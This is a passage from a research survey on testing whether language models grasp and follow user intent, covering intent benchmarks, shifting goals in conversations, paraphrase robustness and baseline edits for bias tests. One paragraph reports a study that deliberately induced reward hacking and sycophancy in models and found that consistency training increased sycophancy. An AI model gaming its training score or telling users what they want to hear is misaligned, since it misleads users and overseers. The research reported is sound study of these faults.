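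A probe doesn't quite test naming, because the researcher supplies the two labels and the classifier chooses between them. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests both abilities in words, using stories in which a character lacks some information. The model says whether the character is aware of it and then predicts what the character will do. Many leading models, including GPT-5, scored above 95% on awareness, but GPT-5 and several others did at least 30% worse on behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) summarises the behaviour scores as below 50%, which is worse than guessing between the question's two options. These models usually predicted that the character would act on information they had said the character lacked. The stories are about fictional characters, not users, but the gap is of the same kind.

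Average scores put limits on the size of such a gap. Let n be the share of items on which a model names the goal correctly, and a the share on which it acts correctly. The share on which it names the goal correctly but acts wrongly is then at least n − a (or zero, if that is negative) and at most 1 − a. If n = 0.95 and a = 0.50, this share is between 45% and 50%. The range is narrow only because the model names the goal correctly almost every time. If n were 0.70 instead, the range would be 20% to 50%, so testers should record both results for each item.

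### Multiple-choice questions about intent

The largest test of naming a goal is *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026), a benchmark built from 49 existing datasets in 12 domains, including everyday requests, customer support, citations and news. The original labels were often too short to understand out of context. For instance, one dataset labeled the purpose of some citations "uses", which Yin and colleagues expanded to "To use data, methods, etc., from the cited paper." They then turned every item into a multiple-choice question with up to ten options, one or more of them correct.

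The full test, the All Set, has 12,909 questions, and a harder selection, the Gem Set, has 470. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit on questions that have several correct answers.

| Model | All Set | Gem Set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.7 | 11.7 |

Random guessing scores about 15, and 17 of the 20 models scored below that on the Gem Set. Low scores were to be expected for 11 of those 17, because they are open models and Yin and colleagues chose the Gem Set from questions that all the open models had got wrong on a first run. Nobody sat the test to produce the human score of 81.1, which is an estimate based largely on how often the original annotators agreed with each other.

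Some of the difficulty probably comes from how the datasets label intentions. After training on the benchmark's training questions, the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 38.1 to 70.5 on the All Set, well above every leading model. On questions about empathetic responses, it rose from 18.5 to 68.8, but it gained only 1.0 point when training left that domain out. On everyday requests, it gained 37 points when training included them and 5 when it didn't. Yin and colleagues stress that every domain improved even when left out, and a few improved a lot. Still, much of the overall gain seems to come from learning how each dataset divides up intentions.

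A multiple-choice score also doesn't measure most of what an assistant has to do. The options supply the goal, so the model doesn't have to identify it unaided. Each text has a fixed answer, so the test doesn't check whether the model would change its answer if the purpose changed. The model also never has to help the user reach the goal, so it could correctly choose "wants to get the car washed" from ten options and then recommend walking to the car wash.

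### Goals that show only in a plan

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) removed the options. In their opening example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account, which leads to overdraft fees. With information about the steps the user expected, it could have detected that they included a card and a date missing from the request.

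The experiment uses 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or operating planetary rovers. A simulated person has several goals but states only some of them, and has false beliefs about the starting situation. The model sees the stated goals, the person's plan, and both the true and the believed starting situations. It must then list all the person's goals. An action that the stated goals don't require is a clue to an unstated goal. For example, if the plan includes calibrating a rover's camera, the person may want a photograph.

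The results varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B found 75% of the hidden goals in the rover problems and listed exactly the right goals in 52% of those problems. Gemma-4-26B found 30% of the hidden goals in the satellite problems and listed exactly the right goals in only 4% of them. Perfect scores may not be possible, because a plan also has side effects the person doesn't care about, and the plan alone doesn't always show which effects are goals.

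No model asked a question unless the prompt told it to. When Sikes and Sreedharan had the models question another language model that played the person, the share of Gemma's goal lists that were exactly right rose from 13% to 42% for block stacking. For the rovers, Qwen's share fell from 52% to 37%, and the share of its answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 5% to 34%. The simulated person sometimes gave false information and sometimes simply listed the goals, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of asking a real user. It also tested only whether the models could list the goals, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot that had worked out the credit card goal would go on to use the card.

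### When the user changes the task

When a test swaps the goal across separate prompts, each prompt contains only one goal. When the goal changes during a conversation, the old goal remains in the text, along with any work the model did for it. The model has to remember the earlier details that still apply and ignore the rest. It also has to work out whether the user's new remark replaces an old requirement, adds to it, or only suggests a possibility. It can fail at any of these even if it would have handled the new goal correctly in a fresh conversation.

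*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) builds such conversations backwards from existing test questions. The last turn always arrives at the original question, so the original answer key still works. Before that, the user may reveal a detail late ("I am vegan"), correct one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (booking a restaurant after looking for one). The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy in percent.

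| What happens in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two late details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two corrections | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

With two of each, all nine models lost between 16 and 22 percentage points in maths. Losses varied more on the other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3 points on database queries and 2 on software repair, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 23 on database queries and none on software repair. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero on software repair, but Tack and colleagues report that several agents ran out of tool calls, so the zeros are weak evidence of whether the models understood the user. The software repair test also has only 50 problems.

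GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% on maths with one change of each kind over four turns, and 82.0% with two changes of each kind over seven turns. The longer conversation doesn't explain the drop, because the model scored 87.5% when the user repeated things to stretch the one-change conversation to seven turns.

However, the user in these conversations announces every change, and the stated requirements alone determine the right answer. A model that follows instructions literally and remembers them would therefore do as well as one that tracks intent. The test measures whether a model keeps up with what the user has said, which is necessary but not sufficient for following a changing purpose. A test closer to the goal swap would keep the question and change only the reason for it. For example, the car wash user might mention halfway through that a friend has already washed the car and that the trip is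 now just for a gift card. The model would then have to revise its advice without a new request.

### Knowing the new goal and still failing

Tack and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 state the user's current goal after each turn of the maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time with two late details, 96% with two corrections and 82% with two switches. It solved 87% of the problems with two switches, so it acted correctly slightly more often than it named the goal, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because naming was scored on every turn and solving only on the final answer. If both scores came from the same items, GPT-5.1 named the goal but failed the problem in at most 13% of cases, far fewer than in the stories about fictional characters.

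Giving the model the goal is another way to separate the two abilities. GPT-5.5's accuracy at writing database queries was 80% when the request came in a single message and 65% after two switches. Restating the full current request at each turn raised the accuracy after two switches to 75%, recovering two thirds of the loss.

In a harder test, *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users replaced some requirements and withdrew others. Qwen3.5-122B's average score fell from 0.778 with a single message to 0.367. Giving it the exact final requirements raised the score to 0.549, recovering 44% of the loss, a smaller recovery than in the previous study. In both studies, a model that had just been given exactly what the user wanted still did worse than in a fresh conversation. The earlier conversation evidently interferes with doing the task as well as with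 working out the goal.

Zhang and colleagues found large losses in all eight models they compared. In the hardest conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 18% of the tasks, down from 59% when it received the final request directly, and GPT-5.4 solved 22%, down from 61%. To check whether length alone was responsible, they gave a model the whole task first and then added turns that changed nothing, which barely lowered its score. But that control also removes the need to collect the task from scattered messages, so the rest of the loss can't all be due to changes of mind.

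Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these effects separately in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, testing eight models on 414 tasks in maths, programming, databases and tool use.

| How the user gives the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| In pieces over several turns | 55.4% |
| In pieces, with two clarifications that change nothing | 51.0% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user proposes and accepts | 49.9% |
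| In pieces, with a change that the user proposes and rejects | 47.4% |

Splitting up the task caused most of the drop in scores. An accepted change lowered them by only about one point more than clarifications of similar length did. Tack and colleagues found a much smaller drop from late details in maths, possibly because they held back only two, while Chen and colleagues revealed the task piece by piece. Either way, the difference in scores between a single message and a changing conversation shouldn't be attributed to the change alone.

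The rejected proposals are the most informative case, because the goal ends up where it started. In one example, a user is buying four bags, considers buying only two and decides against it, so the total should stay at $300. Accuracy was lower after a rejected change than after an accepted one. It also fell, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when the whole task, the proposal and the rejection were in a single message. That version has no earlier turns to forget, so misreading a correction must itself cause some failures. The effect varied a lot between models. Averaged over the four kinds of task, a rejected proposal in the multi-turn version lowered accuracy by about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 19 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

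Conversations can also show a model adjusting late or only partly to a new goal, which a pair of separate prompts can't. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) checks for replies that adopt the new target but still describe the abandoned one. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana and Man, 2025) measures how long an agent takes to adjust after the goal shifts. On airline bookings, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts and a Gemini model from 48.6%, though both models are now old.

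### Goals that users have not yet formed

All of these tests assume that the user knows what they want at each point. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study users who don't. In one example, a user asks for a personal essay, dislikes the formal draft and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" Asking the user what kind of tone they want doesn't help, because they don't know yet. They realise that they want something revealing but restrained only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

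Kim and colleagues built a simulated user whose preferences form a tree, from vague ones to specific ones. The user can't state a specific preference until the model raises it, by asking about it directly or producing something that fits it. They then trained two small models, rewarding each preference the user discovered and penalizing very long replies. Compared with the best alternatives, the trained models uncovered around 10% more preferences in conversations about a third shorter. In a study with 75 people, users were more satisfied and finished their writing tasks sooner.

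Just telling a model to help users discover what they want had mixed results. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked clarifying questions, and its score in drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The simulator's design partly guarantees this result, since simulated users can't answer open questions about preferences they haven't formed. The study with real people is better evidence that the approach helps.

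A goal swap is hard to run on such users because they have no settled purpose to change, and there is no single correct action to score. The standard for a good reply also differs. In the blanket stories, a model that listed every option got no credit for tracking the purpose, but a user who doesn't yet know what they want may need to see several options before choosing.

The options a model shows may also influence which goal the user ends up with. Kim and colleagues leave this out by assuming that users have their preferences from the start and never abandon one they have discovered. A tester could check the first assumption by showing similar users different initial drafts and seeing whether they end up wanting the same essay.

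## Rewording a request while keeping its purpose

Users phrase the same request in different ways, even when they know exactly what they want. If a model's answer changes with the phrasing, a tester has to know that the new wording kept the original meaning before counting the change as the model's error.

Suppose a tester starts from "I want to get my car washed at the car wash 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" A safe rewording is "My car needs a wash, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Is it better to go on foot or by car?" A careless one is "I want to go to the car wash 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" This version no longer mentions a car that needs washing, so walking becomes reasonable advice, and the test would wrongly count a model's switch from "drive" to "walk" as a failure.

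### Making paraphrases and checking them

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used two narrow kinds of edit, replacing words with synonyms and changing sentence structure. The language model Llama-3.3-70B made both. For the structural edits, a parsing program first found the subject, object and clauses of each sentence, and rules determined which changes were possible, such as active to passive. Llama then made one of those changes. Narrow edits help show which kind of change affects a model.

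Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave their rewriting model, GPT-4o mini, more freedom. They asked for five versions of each question that preserved the meaning and avoided negations. (Other researchers pass a prompt through a chain of translations.)

Rewrites of this kind may not resemble anything a real user would type. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a group of users first and turned linguists' descriptions of how that group writes into instructions for the rewriting model. They tried five kinds of rewording, and people checked whether each rewrite followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. The table shows the share of rewrites that passed all three checks.

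| Kind of rewording | Written by GPT-4o | Written by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prepositions | 84.9% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 84.3% | 71.0% |
| Active to passive or the reverse | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Formal style | 91.9% | 88.7% |
| African American English | 63.6% | 80.3% |

Many of the rejected rewrites kept the meaning but failed for other reasons, such as changing too little. Synonym rewrites were the riskiest: about 45% of the rejected ones changed the meaning, or 7% of all synonym rewrites by GPT-4o and 13% of those by DeepSeek-V3. If each of those changes also altered the correct answer, a model that always answered correctly would change its answer on 7% to 13% of the questions and look unreliable.

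Automatic checks catch only some bad rewrites. A common method turns two sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. One such measure, BERTScore, gave nearly every rewrite a high score, and no single cut-off separated good rewrites from bad ones for all five kinds. The careless car wash question is hard to catch because it shares most of its words with the original.

Lunardi and colleagues used the tested models' own answers to check whether their paraphrases kept the original meaning. The number of different answers to a question rose steadily as they added paraphrases, which they took as a sign that the meaning was kept. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce that number, so it would have risen with bad paraphrases too. They also found that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase, which suggests that the paraphrases were about equally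 hard, but not that they meant the same as the original.

### Benchmark questions in new words

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on three benchmarks, and scores fell on all three. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, SQuAD tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage, and AMEGA tests free-form answers about clinical cases.

| Benchmark and measure | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new sentence structure |
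|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the correct answer in percentage points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

They conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Llama also reworded the answer options. One question is about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. Llama changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation", although its instructions were to keep technical terms. The original question tests whether someone knows what Maslow's theory is called. A good student could still work out the reworded answer, but not by recalling the name, because nobody calls the theory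 a ladder of necessities.

The SQuAD results fit this suspicion. The instructions there protected the exact words of the answer in the passage, and synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than changes of structure did. Damaged options might also help to explain why larger models lost more on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84). A model that can use the technical terms may lose correct answers when those terms disappear, while the smallest model scored only 13.3% on the original questions, so its score could not fall far.

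Lunardi and colleagues reworded multiple-choice questions but kept the answer options the same. They gave 34 models about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six versions for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the models scored higher with the original wording than with a random mix of versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

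Some of these paraphrases may also have changed the task. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the model picks the best continuation of a text. But the paraphrasing instructions required GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment, and a completed sentence may no longer fit the original continuations.

Memorization could also explain part of the drop. All six benchmarks date from 2017 to 2020, so their questions may have been in the models' training data, and rewording them would then remove the advantage of having seen the original wording. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, which hints at memorization, but with only six benchmarks the trend wasn't statistically significant.

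The study also shows that more consistent models aren't always more accurate. Consistency correlated positively with accuracy among large models (0.79) but negatively among small ones (−0.51). Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, as one would expect if each of them always picked the same option number. If so, they are real examples of the constant model, which passes every paraphrase test.

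Chataigner and colleagues tested nine fairly small models on filtered rewrites of questions that test for social stereotypes. Accuracy fell or became more variable for almost all of the models. Replacing words with synonyms shifted one measure of bias in Google's Gemma 3 12B by up to 8%. Some of that shift may reflect changed meanings, because the automatic filter let through more bad rewrites for synonyms than for most other kinds of rewording.

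### The same accuracy with different answers

Measuring only the change in accuracy understates how much rewording affects a model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, asked four models multiple-choice questions about pathology slides (microscope images of tissue). Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on any model's accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers.

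Both can be true because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Let b be the share of questions on which a right answer becomes wrong, c the share on which a wrong answer becomes right, and d the share on which one wrong answer replaces another. Then

change in accuracy = c − b

flip rate = b + c + d.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. After a rewording, it gets eight of those 70 wrong, gets eight that it had missed right, and changes from one wrong answer to another on four more. Its accuracy is still 70%, but 20 of its answers changed, so its flip rate is 20%.

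The flip rate matters more to a user than the change in accuracy, because each user sees the answer to one phrasing, not an average over many. The average loss of 7.72 points on MMLU means only that at least 7.72% of answers changed, and the true share could be much higher. Some flips may be chance, since a model that samples its replies can answer the same prompt differently twice. A tester also needs to know how often answers change when the wording stays the same.

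The pathology study also shows that steady answers under rewording can reveal little about how a model reaches them. SlideChat, the model least affected by rewording, answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Its underlying language model, which lacked SlideChat's extra training, scored only 43.5% without the slide. SlideChat had evidently learned which answers were likely and hardly needed the slide. Paraphrasing couldn't reveal this because it doesn't change the slide. The researchers found it by removing the slide, which should have affected the answers, much as a goal swap tests whether a model responds to a change in purpose.

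The flip rate is easier to interpret for opinion questions, because they have no correct answer that a bad rewording could change. For *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 such questions with five paraphrases each. People validated the paraphrases, and five models answered "yes", "no" or "neither" under settings meant to remove randomness. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to the wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent with itself but disagreed with the other models more often.

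Of the studies described so far, this one gives the best evidence that wording alone changed the answers. Alhetelah and Ahmad also conclude that stability depends more on alignment and reasoning design than on model size, but their five models differ in too many ways to establish that. All five are now old.

### Rewordings with little effect

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no reliable effect of rewording on practical decisions. In their benchmark, ProtectionBench, models choose whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be damaged. In one prompt, rain falls on a spaniel in its waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour.

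The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 prompts and told it to keep every number, every physical fact and the order of the two options. Two other models then judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, read naturally and actually changed the wording. Either model could reject a rewrite, and 262 passed. The researchers read 50 of the rewrites and found no changes of meaning.

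Four models answered each rewrite four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal first.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

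Every interval includes zero, but the wide ones are also compatible with a substantial effect. Jev's runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. These are also overall rates, so they could hide many individual changes, as the accuracy figures did in the pathology study. Counting those changes would have needed care, because choices also varied without any rewording. When DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi received the same original prompt four times, they made both choices at least once on more than a third of the prompts.

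Open-ended writing shows a different kind of stability. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They measured similarity by turning the answers into lists of numbers, as in the automatic paraphrase checks. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When they reworded some of the requests, they still found identical phrases in the answers.

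This suggests that rewording often leaves the content of an open-ended answer largely intact, but a high similarity score is weak evidence of that. According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), 20% to 32% of answer pairs that respond to the same prompt with different ideas also score above 0.8. A reply that recommends walking to the car wash and one that recommends driving might well score that high too, since they share a topic and most of their vocabulary. To test whether a model tracks purpose, the tester has to compare what the replies recommend.

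### Why the results differ

The studies disagree largely because they measure different things. The pathology study and the ProtectionBench check both found no reliable change in averages, but only the pathology study also counted how many individual answers changed. The studies that looked at individual answers found that many models changed some of them. So the ProtectionBench result doesn't contradict the others, and counting its changed answers might give a similar result.

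The size of the effect also depends on the type of edit. Kostić and colleagues tested both of their edits on the same questions and models, and on MMLU, substituting synonyms reduced accuracy nearly five times as much as changing the structure. They relied mainly on instructions to keep the meaning intact, whereas the ProtectionBench researchers checked their rewrites and discarded 8% of them. Better screening should reduce the apparent effect of wording, because it removes cases in which the model was right to change its answer.

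Differences between tasks are harder to separate from the rest. The exam questions are old and public, so models may have memorised wording that a rewording removes, whereas ProtectionBench is too new for models to have memorised its wording. Tasks also differ in how sure the model is of its answer, which affects whether a rewording can change it. The earlier score s is positive when a model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. If a rewording adds e to s, the more probable answer changes only if s and s + e have opposite signs. If a typical rewording shifts the score by 1, it can reverse an answer with odds of 2 to 1 (s ≈ 0.7), but not one with odds of 9 to 1 (s ≈ 2.2).

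Confident models should therefore give the same answer when a request is reworded, which fits the finding that the more accurate large models were also more consistent. It also means that a model can be consistently wrong. With an average score of +13.8 on the car wash question, Qwen3-4B would keep its wrong answer under almost any paraphrase.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by applying the same set of human-checked rewordings to exam questions and requests for practical advice, then reporting the flip rate and the change in accuracy for each.

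### A different request for the same purpose

Exam questions are also limited as evidence about intent because their wording asks for exactly what the user wants, which is the right option. A model that tracks intent and one that follows the words literally should therefore do equally well. A test can separate the two only if the user asks for something literally different that serves the same purpose.

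In Clark's calls to merchants about closing times, the wording of the request varied but its purpose stayed the same. Most merchants gave the time even when the caller had asked only a yes-or-no question. The car wash benchmark HOB accidentally includes a similar test of language models, but it can't show whether they track the user's purpose, because its wording reveals that the car is needed.

A better alternative would be "Do I need to take my car keys?" A user who wants a clean car needs them and one who wants a gift card 50 metres away doesn't, so the question doesn't reveal which purpose applies. A model that answers "walk" to the original question and "yes" to the one about keys gives inconsistent advice.

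Correct answers to the two requests are worded differently, so the tester should score each reply by what would happen if the user followed it. Let q₁ be the share of replies to the walk-or-drive question that would get the car to the car wash, and q₂ the same share for the question about keys. Both should be near 1 if the model tracks intent. If q₁ were 0.3 and q₂ were 0.9, the outcome would depend heavily on the form of the request. The test also needs the gift-card version, to catch a model that always favours taking the car.

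People have to check these pairs even more carefully than paraphrases, because a new request can suggest a new purpose, as Clark's credit card questions showed. For example, a user who asks about keys might be wondering whether the car wash attendant will need them. After reading each version, raters should say what they think the user wants, and the tester should keep only pairs where they give the same purpose for both versions.

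### Training models to be consistent

If wording affects models too much, developers could train them to ignore it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ordinary training judges each answer separately and so misses failures that appear only when one compares answers. They propose adding a score φ for pairs of answers y₁ and y₂ to related prompts x₁ and x₂. The score is 0 if the answers are related in the required way and −1 if they aren't. One version of the training objective is to maximise

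L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, L is the ordinary training objective, E is an average over the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. For paraphrases, the required relation is that the answers agree.

The consistency term can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model answers "walk" to a share p of the phrasings of the car wash question. The chance that its answers to two random phrasings agree is

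p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 0.58 when p = 0.7. Agreement is perfect if the model always answers "drive", but also if it always answers "walk". From p = 0.7, agreement rises as the model recommends walking more often, so the consistency term on its own would push it towards the wrong answer. The ordinary objective has to supply the pressure towards "drive".

Pres and colleagues also warn that a model might become so cautious that it never contradicts itself but is no longer useful. They recommend combining consistency with training that rewards helpful, specific answers, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. They acknowledge that consistency could make models too rigid for tasks that depend on context, and they don't argue for perfect consistency.

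Some evidence suggests that training for consistency can strengthen a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers applied this training to models in which they had deliberately induced four kinds of bad behaviour. It reduced some of them, including reward hacking (gaming the training score), but increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers explain that the outcome depends on which behaviours are already stable under the changes used in training, as one would expect from the walk-or-drive calculation. It is not yet known whether faults that arise naturally respond in the same way.

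Training also changes what a paraphrase test can show. Suppose models that respond to meaning pass the test 95% of the time, and models that rely on surface cues pass 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model responds to meaning by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. If training on similar paraphrases raises the second pass rate to 90%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.06. These figures are invented, but any training that helps both kinds of model pass will weaken the evidence in this way.

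Passing the test after training still has practical value, because users who want the same thing get the same answer however they phrase it. A pass can also provide some evidence again if the test uses kinds of rewording that were absent from training, such as dialect for a model trained on synonyms. Pres and colleagues hope that consistency will carry over to new kinds of relation, and such a test would check whether it does. With or without training, a paraphrase test can't show whether a model follows the purpose or the literal request.

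The same framework could train models on goal swaps. Pres and colleagues include relations in which a change to the input should change the output in a corresponding way, as well as ones in which the output should stay the same. A relation for goal swaps would have to specify the action for each purpose, because requiring only that the two actions differ would also reward a model that got both wrong.

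## Separating the effect of a goal from the effect of any edit

A tester can't change the purpose in a prompt without changing some of its words, and even harmless rewordings change some of a model's answers. A new answer after a goal swap may therefore be a response to the new purpose or just to the new wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how easily a tester can mistake general sensitivity to wording for a response to the feature under test.

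They gave 919 medical exam questions to a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each question described a patient and asked for a diagnosis, and the researchers had removed the questions in which the patient's gender mattered medically. When they swapped the gender, the model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence, changing about as many words, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9%, which would look like serious bias on its own, may only reflect the effect of editing the question.

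The reworded sentence is a *baseline edit*, a change that should not matter, used to measure how much the model reacts to any edit. A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), so gender probably had some effect, but a study without the baseline would have overstated that effect about fivefold.

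Even a careful one-word edit changes several things at once. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found that when test sentences state a person's race outright, many models disproportionately classify text associated with White people as negative. They suspect this is because writers often leave "White" unstated, which makes "White president" an odder phrase than "Black president". Swapping the two words therefore changes how odd the phrase is as well as the race. Goal swaps have the same weakness, since making a gift card the reason to visit a car wash also makes the goal more unusual.

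### Yang and colleagues' procedure

The procedure starts with a paraphrase of matching size. For each prompt, Yang and colleagues calculate what share of the tokens (words or parts of words) the edit under test changes. They then have GPT-5.2 reword the original prompt to change about the same share, allowing up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. In one case the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache". They match the size because larger rewordings change more answers. On one question about patient care, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when they changed 60%.

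The next step is to measure how far each edit moves the model's probabilities for the possible answers. If P is the set of probabilities before the edit and Q the set after it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the whiskey models. JSD is 0 if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap.

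Then comes a paired test. For each prompt i, the researchers subtract the divergence that the paraphrase causes from the divergence that the edit under test causes:

D_i = JSD(original, edit under test) − JSD(original, paraphrase).

A t-test then checks whether the average D_i is above zero. Subtracting within each prompt matters because almost any edit will shift a model's answer when that answer is uncertain, and the subtraction largely cancels this shared sensitivity.

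JSD has no sign, so it can't show whether an edit moved the model in the expected direction. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

y_edit,i − y_baseline,i = β d_i + ε_i.

Here y is the model's score for one answer over the other, d_i is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the edit, and ε_i is whatever the edit's direction doesn't explain. If equal numbers of edits go each way, β is half the difference between the average changes in the two directions. Any effect an edit has regardless of its direction, such as making the prompt sound odd, then cancels out.

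### Why flip rates miss real shifts

The flip rate depends as much on how close the model was to switching answers as on how far the edit moved its probabilities. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The JSD is 0.021, but this doesn't count as a flip because the model's preferred answer is still "yes". A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 does count as a flip, although its JSD is only 0.007.

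In Li and colleagues' distance experiment, the need for the car moved six open models towards "drive". At 100 metres, however, they still preferred walking both for the errand that needed the car and for the one that didn't, so their flip rate at that distance would have been zero. That rate would correctly reflect their failure to recommend driving when the car was needed, but it wouldn't show that the purpose had no influence on them.

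In simulated experiments where they knew the true effect, Yang and colleagues found that JSD usually detected moderate effects that flip rates missed. The difference was largest when a model nearly always gave the same answer. On one task, the smaller Llama model answered "yes" to 99 of 100 original prompts, which left few flips to count.

### What survived the comparison

Yang and colleagues applied the procedure to MedPerturb, a set of clinical cases that earlier researchers had used to argue that models are sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. They used 100 cases and tested every combination of four kinds of edit (swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language), three yes-or-no questions about care, two Llama models and five measures, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.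 They could not distinguish the effect of any gender edit from that of paraphrasing.

At the threshold Yang and colleagues used, 120 tests would produce about half a false positive on average if no edit had more effect than a paraphrase. The effect of colourful language is therefore probably real, although the five tests overlap heavily. The null results are less conclusive. A hundred cases are too few to detect small effects, and any paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would have raised the baseline and hidden a real difference. So they conclude only that they could not distinguish these edits from paraphrases, which is a weaker claim than that the edits had no effect.

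Rerunning the unchanged prompt would have been too lenient a control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed more than repeated sampling could explain, but in 12 of those 14 the edit did not significantly exceed the paraphrase. (The two comparisons use different statistics, which may account for part of the gap.)

A real effect remained in a task about occupations. Two Qwen3 models read 4,472 short biographies and chose whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 40%. But the larger model changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often after the gender swap than after a paraphrase. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to the next, so a shift of 0.5 seldom changed the answer.

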